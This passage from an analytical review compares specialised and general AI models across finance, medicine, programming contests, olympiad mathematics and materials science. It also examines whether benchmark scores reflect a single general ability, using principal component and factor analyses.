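Mathematics and programming matter especially in this debate because developers train heavily on both. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) estimates how different kinds of training text affect three benchmarks: HumanEval (short programming problems), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and IFEval (following instructions). A positive coefficient means the text speeds up improvement on the benchmark. Mathematical text had a coefficient of +0.668 for GSM8K and +1.336 for HumanEval. It helped more on HumanEval than code did (+0.467). Code was the most helpful for following instructions (+0.875).

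Other text was less useful. Encyclopedia text had a positive coefficient for GSM8K (+0.239) but a negative one for HumanEval (−0.689), and books had the most negative coefficient on all three benchmarks. The models used to check the resulting predictions were very small, with 30 million and 150 million parameters. The coefficients also apply only to these three benchmarks, which reward exact, structured answers, so they do not imply that books would hurt a model's writing.

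*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of two methods for adding mathematics after a model's main training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example solutions token by token. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own solutions and adjusts it to make the successful ones more likely.

They applied both to Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, using the same mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the example solutions, with its long "thinking" mode on for one version and off for another. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded only correct final answers. They then tested each model on four benchmarks in mathematics, four in other kinds of reasoning (science, programming, planning and medicine) and four that need little reasoning,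 such as answering questions about a text and following instructions. The averages below are calculated from the individual scores, because two of the published averages do not match those scores.

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised, thinking on | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Supervised, thinking off | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
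| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

When two models were trained on the same mathematics problems, the one given supervised fine-tuning with thinking on scored almost as well in mathematics as the one given reinforcement learning, but its average on tasks that need little reasoning fell by more than half. Its score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3, while the reinforcement-learning model's was almost unchanged at 70.0. In programming, the supervised model dropped from 29.7 to 21.9 and the reinforcement-learning model rose to 40.6.

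One planning benchmark makes the gains in other reasoning look more impressive than they are. The original model scored only 10.7 on it, while all three adapted models scored between 65 and 70. Part of that jump may come from better formatting rather than better planning, because a base model has had little practice at answering questions in a required format. Without that benchmark, supervised fine-tuning with thinking enabled barely changes the average (from 36.6 to 37.5), while reinforcement learning still raises it to 46.2.

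Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing open models. Those adapted with reinforcement learning consistently transferred more of their mathematical gains than those adapted with supervised fine-tuning, whatever their size or family. The transfer score divides a model's relative gain in other areas by its relative gain in mathematics. Its size can be misleading because a small gain in mathematics inflates it, so whether the score is positive or negative is more informative. In the controlled experiment, the supervised model with thinking off got by far the highest transfer score for other reasoning, largely because it had improved so little in mathematics.

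Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting because it changes the model less. In the controlled experiment, it shifted the probabilities of the model's output tokens less than supervised fine-tuning did, and on mathematics it mainly affected logical connectives such as "but" and "so". Measurements of the network's internal activity give weaker support for this explanation. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average internal shift was 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for supervised fine-tuning with thinking on. The scores were much further apart, at 53.2 and 21.1, so the size of the internal shift cannot explain the difference by itself.

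The experiment also leaves unclear whether the damage comes from supervised learning itself or from imitating unfamiliar text, because the supervised models learned from another model's writing and the reinforcement-learning model learned from its own. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions would distinguish the two explanations.

### A skill that depends on another skill

The experiments so far measure whether one ability helps or harms another, but they cannot identify what caused an individual failure. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, designed a game in which every correct answer is known. Each board has four weights in five slots. The lower skill is adding up the weight in each slot, and the upper skill is predicting what kind of board will come next.

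A board is low if the sum in its first slot is at most 12, high if it is at least 24, and neutral otherwise. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board is low with probability ½, neutral with probability ¼ and high with probability ¼. When it is on, the probabilities of low and high are swapped. Predicting the next board well therefore requires the first slot's sum and a memory of earlier boards, but not the other four sums.

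Tsiokos trained small networks of about 40,000 parameters on the upper skill alone. To test what they had learned of the lower skill, he fitted a simple classifier to each network's internal state. The classifier correctly identified the first slot's sum, which the networks needed for their predictions, on 26–37% of boards before training and 97–98% afterwards. Its accuracy for the other slots fell from 24–37% to 5–10%.

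The networks' predictions were almost perfect on average, but on specially constructed sequences the largest error in each network was about 0.25, the error it would make if it had the switch in the wrong position. In a later experiment with more varied sequences, three networks misread a total of 473 boards, 433 of which had a first-slot sum within 1 of a cutoff (12 or 24). Tsiokos also examined 162 selected sequences and found 42 failures. In 20, the network had misread the current board; three were linked to its memory of earlier boards, and 19 were unexplained. Weakness in the lower skill therefore accounts for at most about half of these failures.

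Networks that also learned the lower skill, reporting the sums, misread more boards (473–815) than networks trained only to predict (58–328). In a separate comparison, feeding the reported sums into the prediction cut the total misread by three networks from 1,693 boards to 199. The format of the sums also mattered. With perfectly accurate sums, three networks misread 2 boards in total when each possible sum had its own input, but 448 when the sums were given as ordinary numbers.

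The lower skill was also easy to lose. Tsiokos started with a network that added correctly on all 1,555 test sequences and trained it further on prediction alone. After one training step, it added correctly on 393, 5 and 518 sequences in three runs. When he kept this training from changing the part of the network that did the adding, the network stayed correct on all 1,555.

In Gans's model, uneven performance comes from gaps in what a system has seen. The matched networks in this game saw the same data, so such gaps cannot explain the differences between them. Whether a skill was connected to the task, and whether later training preserved it, also mattered. But this is one artificial game with three runs per condition, and Tsiokos designed it around his own theory. He leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way.

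### The gap between these experiments and frontier models

Aghajanyan and colleagues trained three models with 30 billion parameters, but no other model in these experiments had more than 14 billion. Controlled comparisons require many runs and are expensive even at this scale. The 268 runs by Khandelwal and colleagues took roughly 300,000 hours on specialised processors. Frontier developers could afford larger comparisons, but Khandelwal and colleagues describe these developers' training mixtures as trade secrets. Longpre and colleagues found that the Llama 3 report was the only one from a commercial laboratory to discuss multilingual scaling laws, and it did so only briefly.

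Interference usually shrank as models grew, so small experiments probably overstate how much a frontier model loses by covering one more language or kind of data. That reasoning applies less well to forgetting. Huan and colleagues' controlled comparison used a single base model trained only on mathematics, whereas a developer can mix many subjects and both methods.

Most of the experiments on languages and media also measured loss rather than performance on tasks. A 2% rise in a model's loss on Swahili text might have no visible effect on its translations, or it might come from failures on one important kind of sentence. Measuring how much breadth worsens performance in ways users would notice requires testing the finished systems on the same tasks.

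## Specialised and general systems compared on the same tasks

Comparisons between specialised and general models are of two kinds. A same-generation comparison uses a general model built with similar methods and a similar budget, so it measures how much specialising improves performance. A cross-generation comparison uses a general model that is newer, larger or both. It can help a buyer choose a system, but if the general model does better, that may only reflect its bigger budget. Most of the well-known cases of general models catching up with specialised ones are cross-generation comparisons.

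### Finance

In March 2023 the data company Bloomberg described a language model that it had trained from scratch on financial and general text. According to *BloombergGPT* (2023), the model had 50.6 billion parameters and was trained on 569 billion tokens. GPT-3, then almost three years old, had taken 1.82 times as much computation to train as Bloomberg's model. GPT-NeoX, an open general model with 20 billion parameters, had taken a third as much as Bloomberg's.

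OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared their own GPT-4 test results with Bloomberg's published results. Scores in the table below are out of 100. The older general models are GPT-NeoX, OPT-66B and BLOOM-176B, and the last column gives the score of a small model trained for that task alone.

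| Task | Best older general model | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news sentences | 50 | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular company or asset | 53.1 | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 79.4 | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61.0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Numerical questions in a conversation | 36.3 | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

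The first two columns of scores compare models of nearly the same generation. BloombergGPT scored higher than BLOOM on four of the five tasks, even though BLOOM was 3.5 times its size, and its general performance suffered little. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on general benchmarks it was the best of the models of similar size, and that only much larger models did better.

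GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four tasks, with a 33-point lead on the numerical questions. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may be the reason. The two models came out in the same month, so the difference in "generation" between them is one of resources and methods, not release date. The result shows that a much better-funded general model can overtake a specialist, but not that Bloomberg would have done better to spend its own budget on a general model.

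In the last column, the small models still clearly beat GPT-4 at classifying headlines and finding names. The model for finding names used a classic statistical method and was trained on similar financial documents. When researchers trained it on general text instead, its score fell from 82.7 to 17.2. GPT-4 did better at reasoning with numbers. On a related set of single questions, it scored 78.0% when prompted to work step by step, compared with 68.9% for the task-specific model and 91.2% for human experts.

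Recent finance models are mostly fine-tuned versions of open general models, and they still trail general models. The best of them averaged 35.7% in *BizFinBench.v2* (2026), 5.6 points below Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size. The largest Qwen3 model scored 53.3%. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in financial documents, using F1, a score that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The finance model DianJin-R1-7B scored 15.8%, better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the general model it is based on. Qwen3-8B, a slightly larger general model from the next generation, scored 40.0%.

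*RealFin* (2026) offers some evidence in favour of specialised models. General models achieved nearly all of the best scores on the original exam questions, but finance models achieved about a fifth of the best scores on versions with information missing. The general models tended to guess rather than notice that information was missing.

### Medicine

Med-PaLM 2 was Google's general model PaLM 2 with further training on medical questions. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it scored 86.5%, while GPT-4 scored 81.4% when given five worked examples. Med-PaLM 2 also beat GPT-4 on six of the eight other medical datasets in the same suite, tied on one and scored 0.1 points lower on the last.

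Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, reversed the result without changing GPT-4's parameters. Their method, Medprompt, first has GPT-4 write its reasoning for each question in a dataset's training set and discards the reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. For each test question, it finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt selects the most frequent answer.

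Medprompt raised GPT-4's MedQA score to 90.2% with five calls to the model per question, compared with up to 44 for Med-PaLM 2's most elaborate method. GPT-4 with Medprompt led on eight of the nine datasets and tied on the ninth. Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset while developing the method. GPT-4 did slightly better on those questions (91.3%) than on the rest (90.6%), so the method was probably not tuned too closely to the questions they could see.

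Medprompt's techniques are not specific to medicine. They raised GPT-4's scores by 7.3 points on eight datasets from other subjects, including law, accounting and nursing, and by 7.1 points on the medical ones. But for the medical questions, GPT-4 still received medical training questions and answers, in its prompt rather than through fine-tuning. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the need for fine-tuning than against the need for specialist material. The researchers were also not neutral, since they worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and one had moved to OpenAI.

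*From Medprompt to o1* (2024) explains the history in terms of scale: medical pretraining was crucial when models were small, but larger general models later did better without it. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful test of that explanation because it includes both kinds of comparison. It ranks 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks by win rate, a weighted average of how often a model beats the others.

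Most medical models beat the general models they came from. On questions with checkable answers, MedGemma 27B had a win rate of 0.502, compared with 0.461 for Gemma 3 27B, and the 4-billion-parameter versions scored 0.378 and 0.321. Baichuan-M2 scored 0.552 and its base, Qwen2.5 32B, scored 0.500, though part of this gap may come from training in step-by-step reasoning, which the base lacked. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored slightly higher than Baichuan-M2, at 0.559. On open-ended tasks, Baichuan-M2 kept its lead, at 0.476 to 0.413.

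General models from the large laboratories led both halves of the suite, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview first on checkable questions (0.663) and GPT-5.2 first on open-ended tasks (0.639). So medical training usually improved a given model, but on checkable questions one new generation of general models cancelled the gain. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern among small models. Medical adaptation improved two models by about 17% and 20% relative to their bases, but Qwen3-8B, which had none, had the highest average.

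Specialising can also partly make up for a model's smaller size. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model further on German medical text, and it then won about 3.5 times as many comparisons with a 24-billion-parameter general model as before. This doesn't mean that the small model won most of the comparisons, since it may have won few before the training. Adaptation may also reduce a model's general ability. One 70-billion-parameter model in *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) lost 13.4 points on general benchmarks, although another model gained slightly.

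Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two commercial assistants for doctors. *Nature Medicine* later published the study, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the general models (TechTarget, *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*). EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing-exam questions, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. In open-ended medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, while the clinical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

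Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reached the opposite conclusion. They took 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence and asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of answers in their own specialties, without knowing which system had written each answer. For accuracy, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses was +24.7 for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5.

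The two studies probably disagree mainly because they used different types of test. An exam question has one correct answer, whereas the physicians judged whole answers and spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison. They also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its pairs. Newer general models cannot explain the disagreement, because both studies included Gemini 3.1 Pro.

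Feng and colleagues' design may also have favoured OpenEvidence, since the questions came from its users and the company sent out the surveys. OpenEvidence still came first, though by smaller margins, on questions from the public benchmark HealthBench. The opposing study has problems too. One reviewer in its *Peer Review File* accepted that general models might well score higher on standard benchmarks but saw "fundamental flaws" in the first draft's design and conclusions. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, points to a lack of independent evaluations and of evidence on whether either kind of system improves patients' health. Until that evidence exists, the general models' lead on exams is much better established than their value to doctors.

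### Contest programming and olympiad mathematics

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI compared three of its systems. o1 was a general reasoning model. o1-ioi was o1 trained further on programming with reinforcement learning and given a hand-built strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. o3 was a later general model with more reinforcement learning and no hand-built strategy.

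On simulated contests from the website Codeforces, o1 had a rating of 1673. With the extra training, o1-ioi reached 1807, and with its full strategy for selecting solutions it reached 2214, better than 98% of human competitors. Specialising a model of the same generation therefore added 541 points, about three-quarters of them from the selection strategy. The later model o3 reached 2724.

o1-ioi entered the IOI under the contestants' rules, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions for each. It wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem and grouped together those that gave the same outputs on test inputs. It then ranked the groups to decide what to submit. It scored 213 points out of 600, about the median for contestants. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored about 156.

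OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems. For each problem, o3 wrote about 1,000 programs, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation. The submissions scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. For some problems, o3 wrote a slow but simple program to check a faster one, although nobody had designed that step for it. According to OpenAI, o3's training data ended before the contest.

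The result shows that a hand-built strategy became unnecessary within one generation. It is weaker evidence that training on programming became unnecessary, because o3 had far more reinforcement learning than o1 and the report does not break that training down by subject. Specialised strategies have remained useful for other models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) got gpt-oss-120b, an open general model, to gold-medal level on the 2025 contest with a procedure much like the one for o1-ioi. They generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs for each part of the problem in turn.

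Mathematics went through a similar change. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, a system for writing formal proofs, and AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry specialist, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. People first translated the problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's general model Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

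The problems were different in the two years, so the seven-point gap is only a rough guide. Gemini had also had extra training on mathematical reasoning and access to a collection of good solutions, so it was not a purely general system. Software can verify a formal system's proofs, whereas people had to grade the ones in ordinary language, and the scores don't reflect this advantage.

### Where specialists lead

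Chess, protein structure and weather forecasting are the usual examples of subjects where specialised systems remain ahead. A chess engine such as Stockfish examines millions of positions a second, which a language model cannot do when choosing a move. But search is only part of the difference, since a network of the same basic type as a language model can play very strong chess if its training concentrates on chess. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. Without any search, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people and played better than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general model.

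In the other two subjects, the best-known results do not compare specialised systems with general models. AlphaFold, the main example in Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialisation, became famous for outperforming other methods of predicting protein structure. GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind described in 2023, was trained on 39 years of weather records and beat the leading European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Both systems take in and produce large arrays of numbers that general language models rarely handle directly. Their success shows how well narrowly trained systems can perform, but not how much worse a general model would be if trained on the same data.

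*FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tests models on 330 multiple-choice problems from materials science research, on subjects such as aircraft materials and semiconductors. Each problem describes a real study, and the model must identify, without tools, what the study found or what follows from its evidence. GPT-6 Astra was the best general model, at 53.7%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 51.4%.

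Chen and colleagues then adapted Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. They first trained it on 10.9 billion tokens, mostly from papers on materials, with general text making up a fifth of the mixture to limit forgetting. They then trained it on 133,000 examples of questions and instructions, most of them not about materials. Finally, they trained it to reproduce, from the problem alone, the answers it gave when it could also read relevant evidence. Its score rose from 36.7% to 55.4%. Its average on six general benchmarks rose slightly, from 79.0% to 79.8%, despite a loss of 2.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

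The gain of 18.7 points over the same base model is large. The specialist's score of 55.4% is only 1.7 points above Astra's and well within Astra's 95% confidence interval (48.9–58.4%), so the two are tied on this evidence. Matching a leading general model is still a notable result for a small specialist.

The same team, led from Nanyang Technological University and the company Shanghai Mataria Technology, built both the benchmark and the specialist model. They report that no FrontierMat problem or answer entered the training data. However, they excluded only papers from 2026 onwards and a random 1% of earlier papers, so the specialist's training data could have included some of the studies whose results it had to infer. The general models' training data might have included them too.

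The scoring rule may also have helped the specialist. On problems with several correct options, a model gets half a point for an incomplete but otherwise correct answer and nothing if it includes a wrong option. Most general models chose all the correct options plus at least one wrong one on 35–49% of these problems, compared with 19% for Astra and 5% for the adapted model. The adapted model's training had included materials questions in which it judged each option separately, so some of its gain may come from more cautious answering. Caution is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the model also improved by 8.6 and 14.0 points on two materials benchmarks built by other teams.

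### Specialists made from generalists

BloombergGPT was trained as a specialist from the start, but most of today's specialists are adapted from general models. Adapting the materials model took about 2% as many tokens as training BloombergGPT because its base model could already read and reason. MedGemma is a version of Gemma, and TechTarget describes OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI as tools built on language models. When such a system beats a general model, its success is partly due to general training. It also inherits the base model's limits, and *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* attributes the low scores of finance models built on older bases to this. A specialist can therefore fall behind just because its developer has not yet repeated the adaptation on a newer model.

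General models can use specialists as tools. A language model that passes a position to Stockfish and reports the move it returns will play superb chess, though the model's own chess ability has not changed. Testing whether breadth has reduced a model's own depth therefore requires switching the tools off, as Chen and colleagues did.

*MedMeta* (2026) measured the effects of specialisation and outside help in one experiment. It compared Gemma, a general model, with MedGemma, its medical version, at writing the conclusions of medical meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones). When the models relied on memory alone, language models acting as judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly better. When a retrieval system supplied source material, neither those judges nor human experts found a significant difference between the two.

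## Whether benchmark scores reflect one general ability or several

General models have caught up with specialists in several unrelated subjects within a few years, which suggests that progress in one ability may bring progress in others. Researchers test this by comparing many models' scores on many benchmarks to see whether the models that do well on one also do well on the rest. If they nearly always do, a single number describes most of the differences between models; otherwise, a model's programming score is a poor guide to its ability in medicine.

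### From a table of scores to components

The analysis starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per benchmark. Because benchmarks use different scales, the researcher rescales each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. The results form a correlation matrix, which for twelve benchmarks contains 66 distinct correlations.

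Principal component analysis condenses this matrix into components, which are weighted sums of its columns. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most between models. Each later component is the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with all earlier ones. A component's eigenvalue is the variance it captures. The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, so a first eigenvalue of 9 in a table of 12 benchmarks means the first component accounts for 75% of the variance.

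If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, then

first component's share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, the share is 81%. Real correlations are never all equal, but the formula comes close for most of the tables discussed below, so the share is largely another way of expressing the average correlation. It also depends on the number of benchmarks. Even if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the formula would give 8% for 12 benchmarks and 25% for four.

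Some correlations in a small table arise by chance, and parallel analysis allows for them. The researcher generates many random tables of the same size and keeps a component of the real table only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the corresponding random eigenvalues. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 models on 12 benchmarks. For a table of that size, the first eigenvalue had to exceed 1.79 and the second 1.57. The simpler Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1.

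Many studies instead use factor analysis, which separates the variance that benchmarks share from the variance specific to each one, such as the effect of an unusual question format. Researchers usually report a factor's share as a percentage of the shared variance alone, so it isn't comparable with a principal component's share of the total variance.

### One large dimension and an uncertain number of small ones

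Studies consistently find that models' scores on different benchmarks correlate positively. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published one of the largest of these studies in 2024, covering 591 models and 12 tests. According to Zhu, the average correlation between their tests was 0.73, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the general factor explained about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac described this factor as a measure of achievement rather than intelligence, because they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

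Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, using models' ranks instead of their scores. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore typically almost as good a guide to its rank in another category as to its rank on another benchmark in the same category. Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models.

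There is much less agreement on how many smaller dimensions accompany the large one. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used by far the biggest sample, comparing the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of task from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, including detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. Correlations between the tasks ranged from 0.11 to 0.93 and averaged 0.64. The first eigenvalue was 11.70 out of 19, so the largest dimension explained 62% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept five dimensions.

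Zhu and Kearns also describe two other studies that found different numbers of factors. Ryan Burnell and three co-authors found three in 2023, and Aviya Maimon and colleagues found eight in 2026.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Rule | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | parallel analysis | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | parallel analysis | 5 |
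| Burnell and co-authors, 2023 | 29 | 27 | parallel analysis | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues, 2026 | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a threshold for total variance | 8 |

Studies with more tests tend to find more dimensions, as we would expect, because an ability can form its own dimension only if several tests depend on it, and five tests can support few such dimensions. The rule for choosing how many dimensions to keep also matters. In Zhu's table, parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule both keep one, while another common criterion, which adds a factor whenever it improves the fit enough, keeps four. Because the counts depend on both the tests and the rule, we wouldn't read them as the number of abilities that models have.

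Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a possible second dimension in the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single score per model. The first component accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on every benchmark shown. The second, which was borderline under parallel analysis, had positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. Epoch AI estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which could make the data look more orderly than they are.

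Epoch AI considers two possible explanations for why one dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" explanation, models have a single underlying ability that improves their performance at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay separately to improve each one because customers want them all. Both would produce roughly the same correlations. Epoch AI regards the Claude dimension as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and long tasks without its models becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics.

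Training experiments are better evidence, because they change one ability and measure the others. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics also raised programming scores, which the contingent explanation does not predict. Supervised training on the same problems lowered programming scores. So there seems to be some common ability, but whether training improves it depends on the method.

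### The effect of release date and model size

Scores on different benchmarks can correlate across models because newer models are better at almost everything. Even two abilities with nothing in common would correlate across models released between 2019 and 2026 if developers had improved both. Similarly, among schoolchildren of all ages, those with larger feet know more words because they tend to be older, and the correlation would nearly vanish in a class of seven-year-olds.

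Researchers can adjust for release date by fitting a line that predicts each benchmark score from it, then analysing how far each model falls above or below the line. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute did this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, with 19 models and five benchmarks. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark. After the adjustment, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, though all ten correlations remained positive, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

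Zhu used more recent data, taken in July 2026 from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on every model. Each row is one model at one reasoning setting, and 96 rows had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, with an eigenvalue of 9.53. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the required 1.57. A larger sample would lower that requirement towards 1, which is still above 0.91.

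To measure the effect of release date, Zhu switched to factor analysis and extracted three factors. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after adjusting for release date. The choice of three factors was not based on a rule, but with only one, this share would be 100% by definition. The 95% interval for the drop of 14.9 percentage points runs from −5.3 to +32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points.

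Zhu set a threshold of 15 points in advance and reports that the main analysis missed it. That is good practice, but the threshold matters less than how much the first factor's share changes with the choice of analysis. Without adjusting for date, that share is 74.5% in the main analysis, 90.2% with one row per model and 94.5% with ranks instead of scores.

Adjusting for date also removes real progress. The adjusted correlations are useful to someone choosing between models released at about the same time, but they can't show how much of the improvement over the years was general. They also don't rule out other common causes, such as model size. Developers often release a large, expensive model and a small, cheap one on the same day, and the large one is usually better at most things.

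Kearns argues that the general factor is an artifact of model size. When he adjusted the scores on each task for the number of parameters, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He then built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities. In that model, three factors accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance replaced the dominant factor, which had accounted for 72%.

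Kearns's own results don't support such a strong conclusion. After he adjusted for model size, the first eigenvalue was still 9.34, or 49% of the variance, so models of equal size still differ along a large common dimension. The split into three factors seems to come from a change of scale rather than from the adjustment for size. When Kearns added model size, he also converted the scores to a logistic scale, which stretches differences near the top and bottom. When he only converted the scores, he got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14% of the variance. Even if size explained all the common variation, it could do so by causing general ability, just as hours of training may predict how well a person runs, swims and cycles because training makes them fitter.

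### How much a single index misses

A single index could describe most differences between models and still miss useful information. A researcher can test for this by leaving out one benchmark, predicting its scores from the others, and checking whether several factors predict them better than a plain average does.

Zhu ran this test mainly to learn whether "economic" benchmarks measure anything distinctive. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid or practical work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line tasks), τ³-Banking (banking procedures) and τ²-Bench (conversations in which the model uses tools). The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions.

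The economic benchmarks did not form a separate dimension under parallel analysis. When Zhu adjusted for date and forced three factors, they grouped on the first, with loadings (the weights linking each benchmark to a factor) of 0.50 to 1.01. But this exploratory factor was not specific to economic work, since a test of broad knowledge also had a loading of 0.69 on it and another command-line test had 0.82.

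In the prediction test, Zhu fitted the factors on part of the sample and predicted scores for models outside it, so the hidden scores could not influence the result. A plain average of the other 11 benchmarks explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden economic benchmark, and three factors explained 80.8%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) for the economic benchmark and by 0.048 for the non-economic benchmarks.

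The average loses a little information about every kind of benchmark, not just the economic ones. The gain over the single average appeared only with linear prediction methods. Methods based on decision trees did better with the single average, though they predicted the economic benchmarks less accurately overall. The test also hid only one economic benchmark at a time and kept the other three among the predictors. Hiding all four together would have been a harder test of whether ordinary academic benchmarks can stand in for them.

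Kearns ran a similar test on BIG-Bench Hard. His capability estimates predicted the best models' scores on a hidden task with a lower average error than principal components did (1.156 compared with 1.473), but the difference was not statistically significant. Both studies are consistent with abilities beyond the general one, but neither found that those abilities add much to predictions of these benchmarks.

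### Did the general factor peak and then weaken?

Krakauer argues that models' abilities improved together while developers were all building larger versions of the same design, and began to diverge once developers added step-by-step reasoning, tools and specialised training. He divides the models into four periods and compares them on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval). The last column of the table below gives the share of variance that the first component must exceed under parallel analysis.

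| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Share required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | too few models |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 64% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | too few models |

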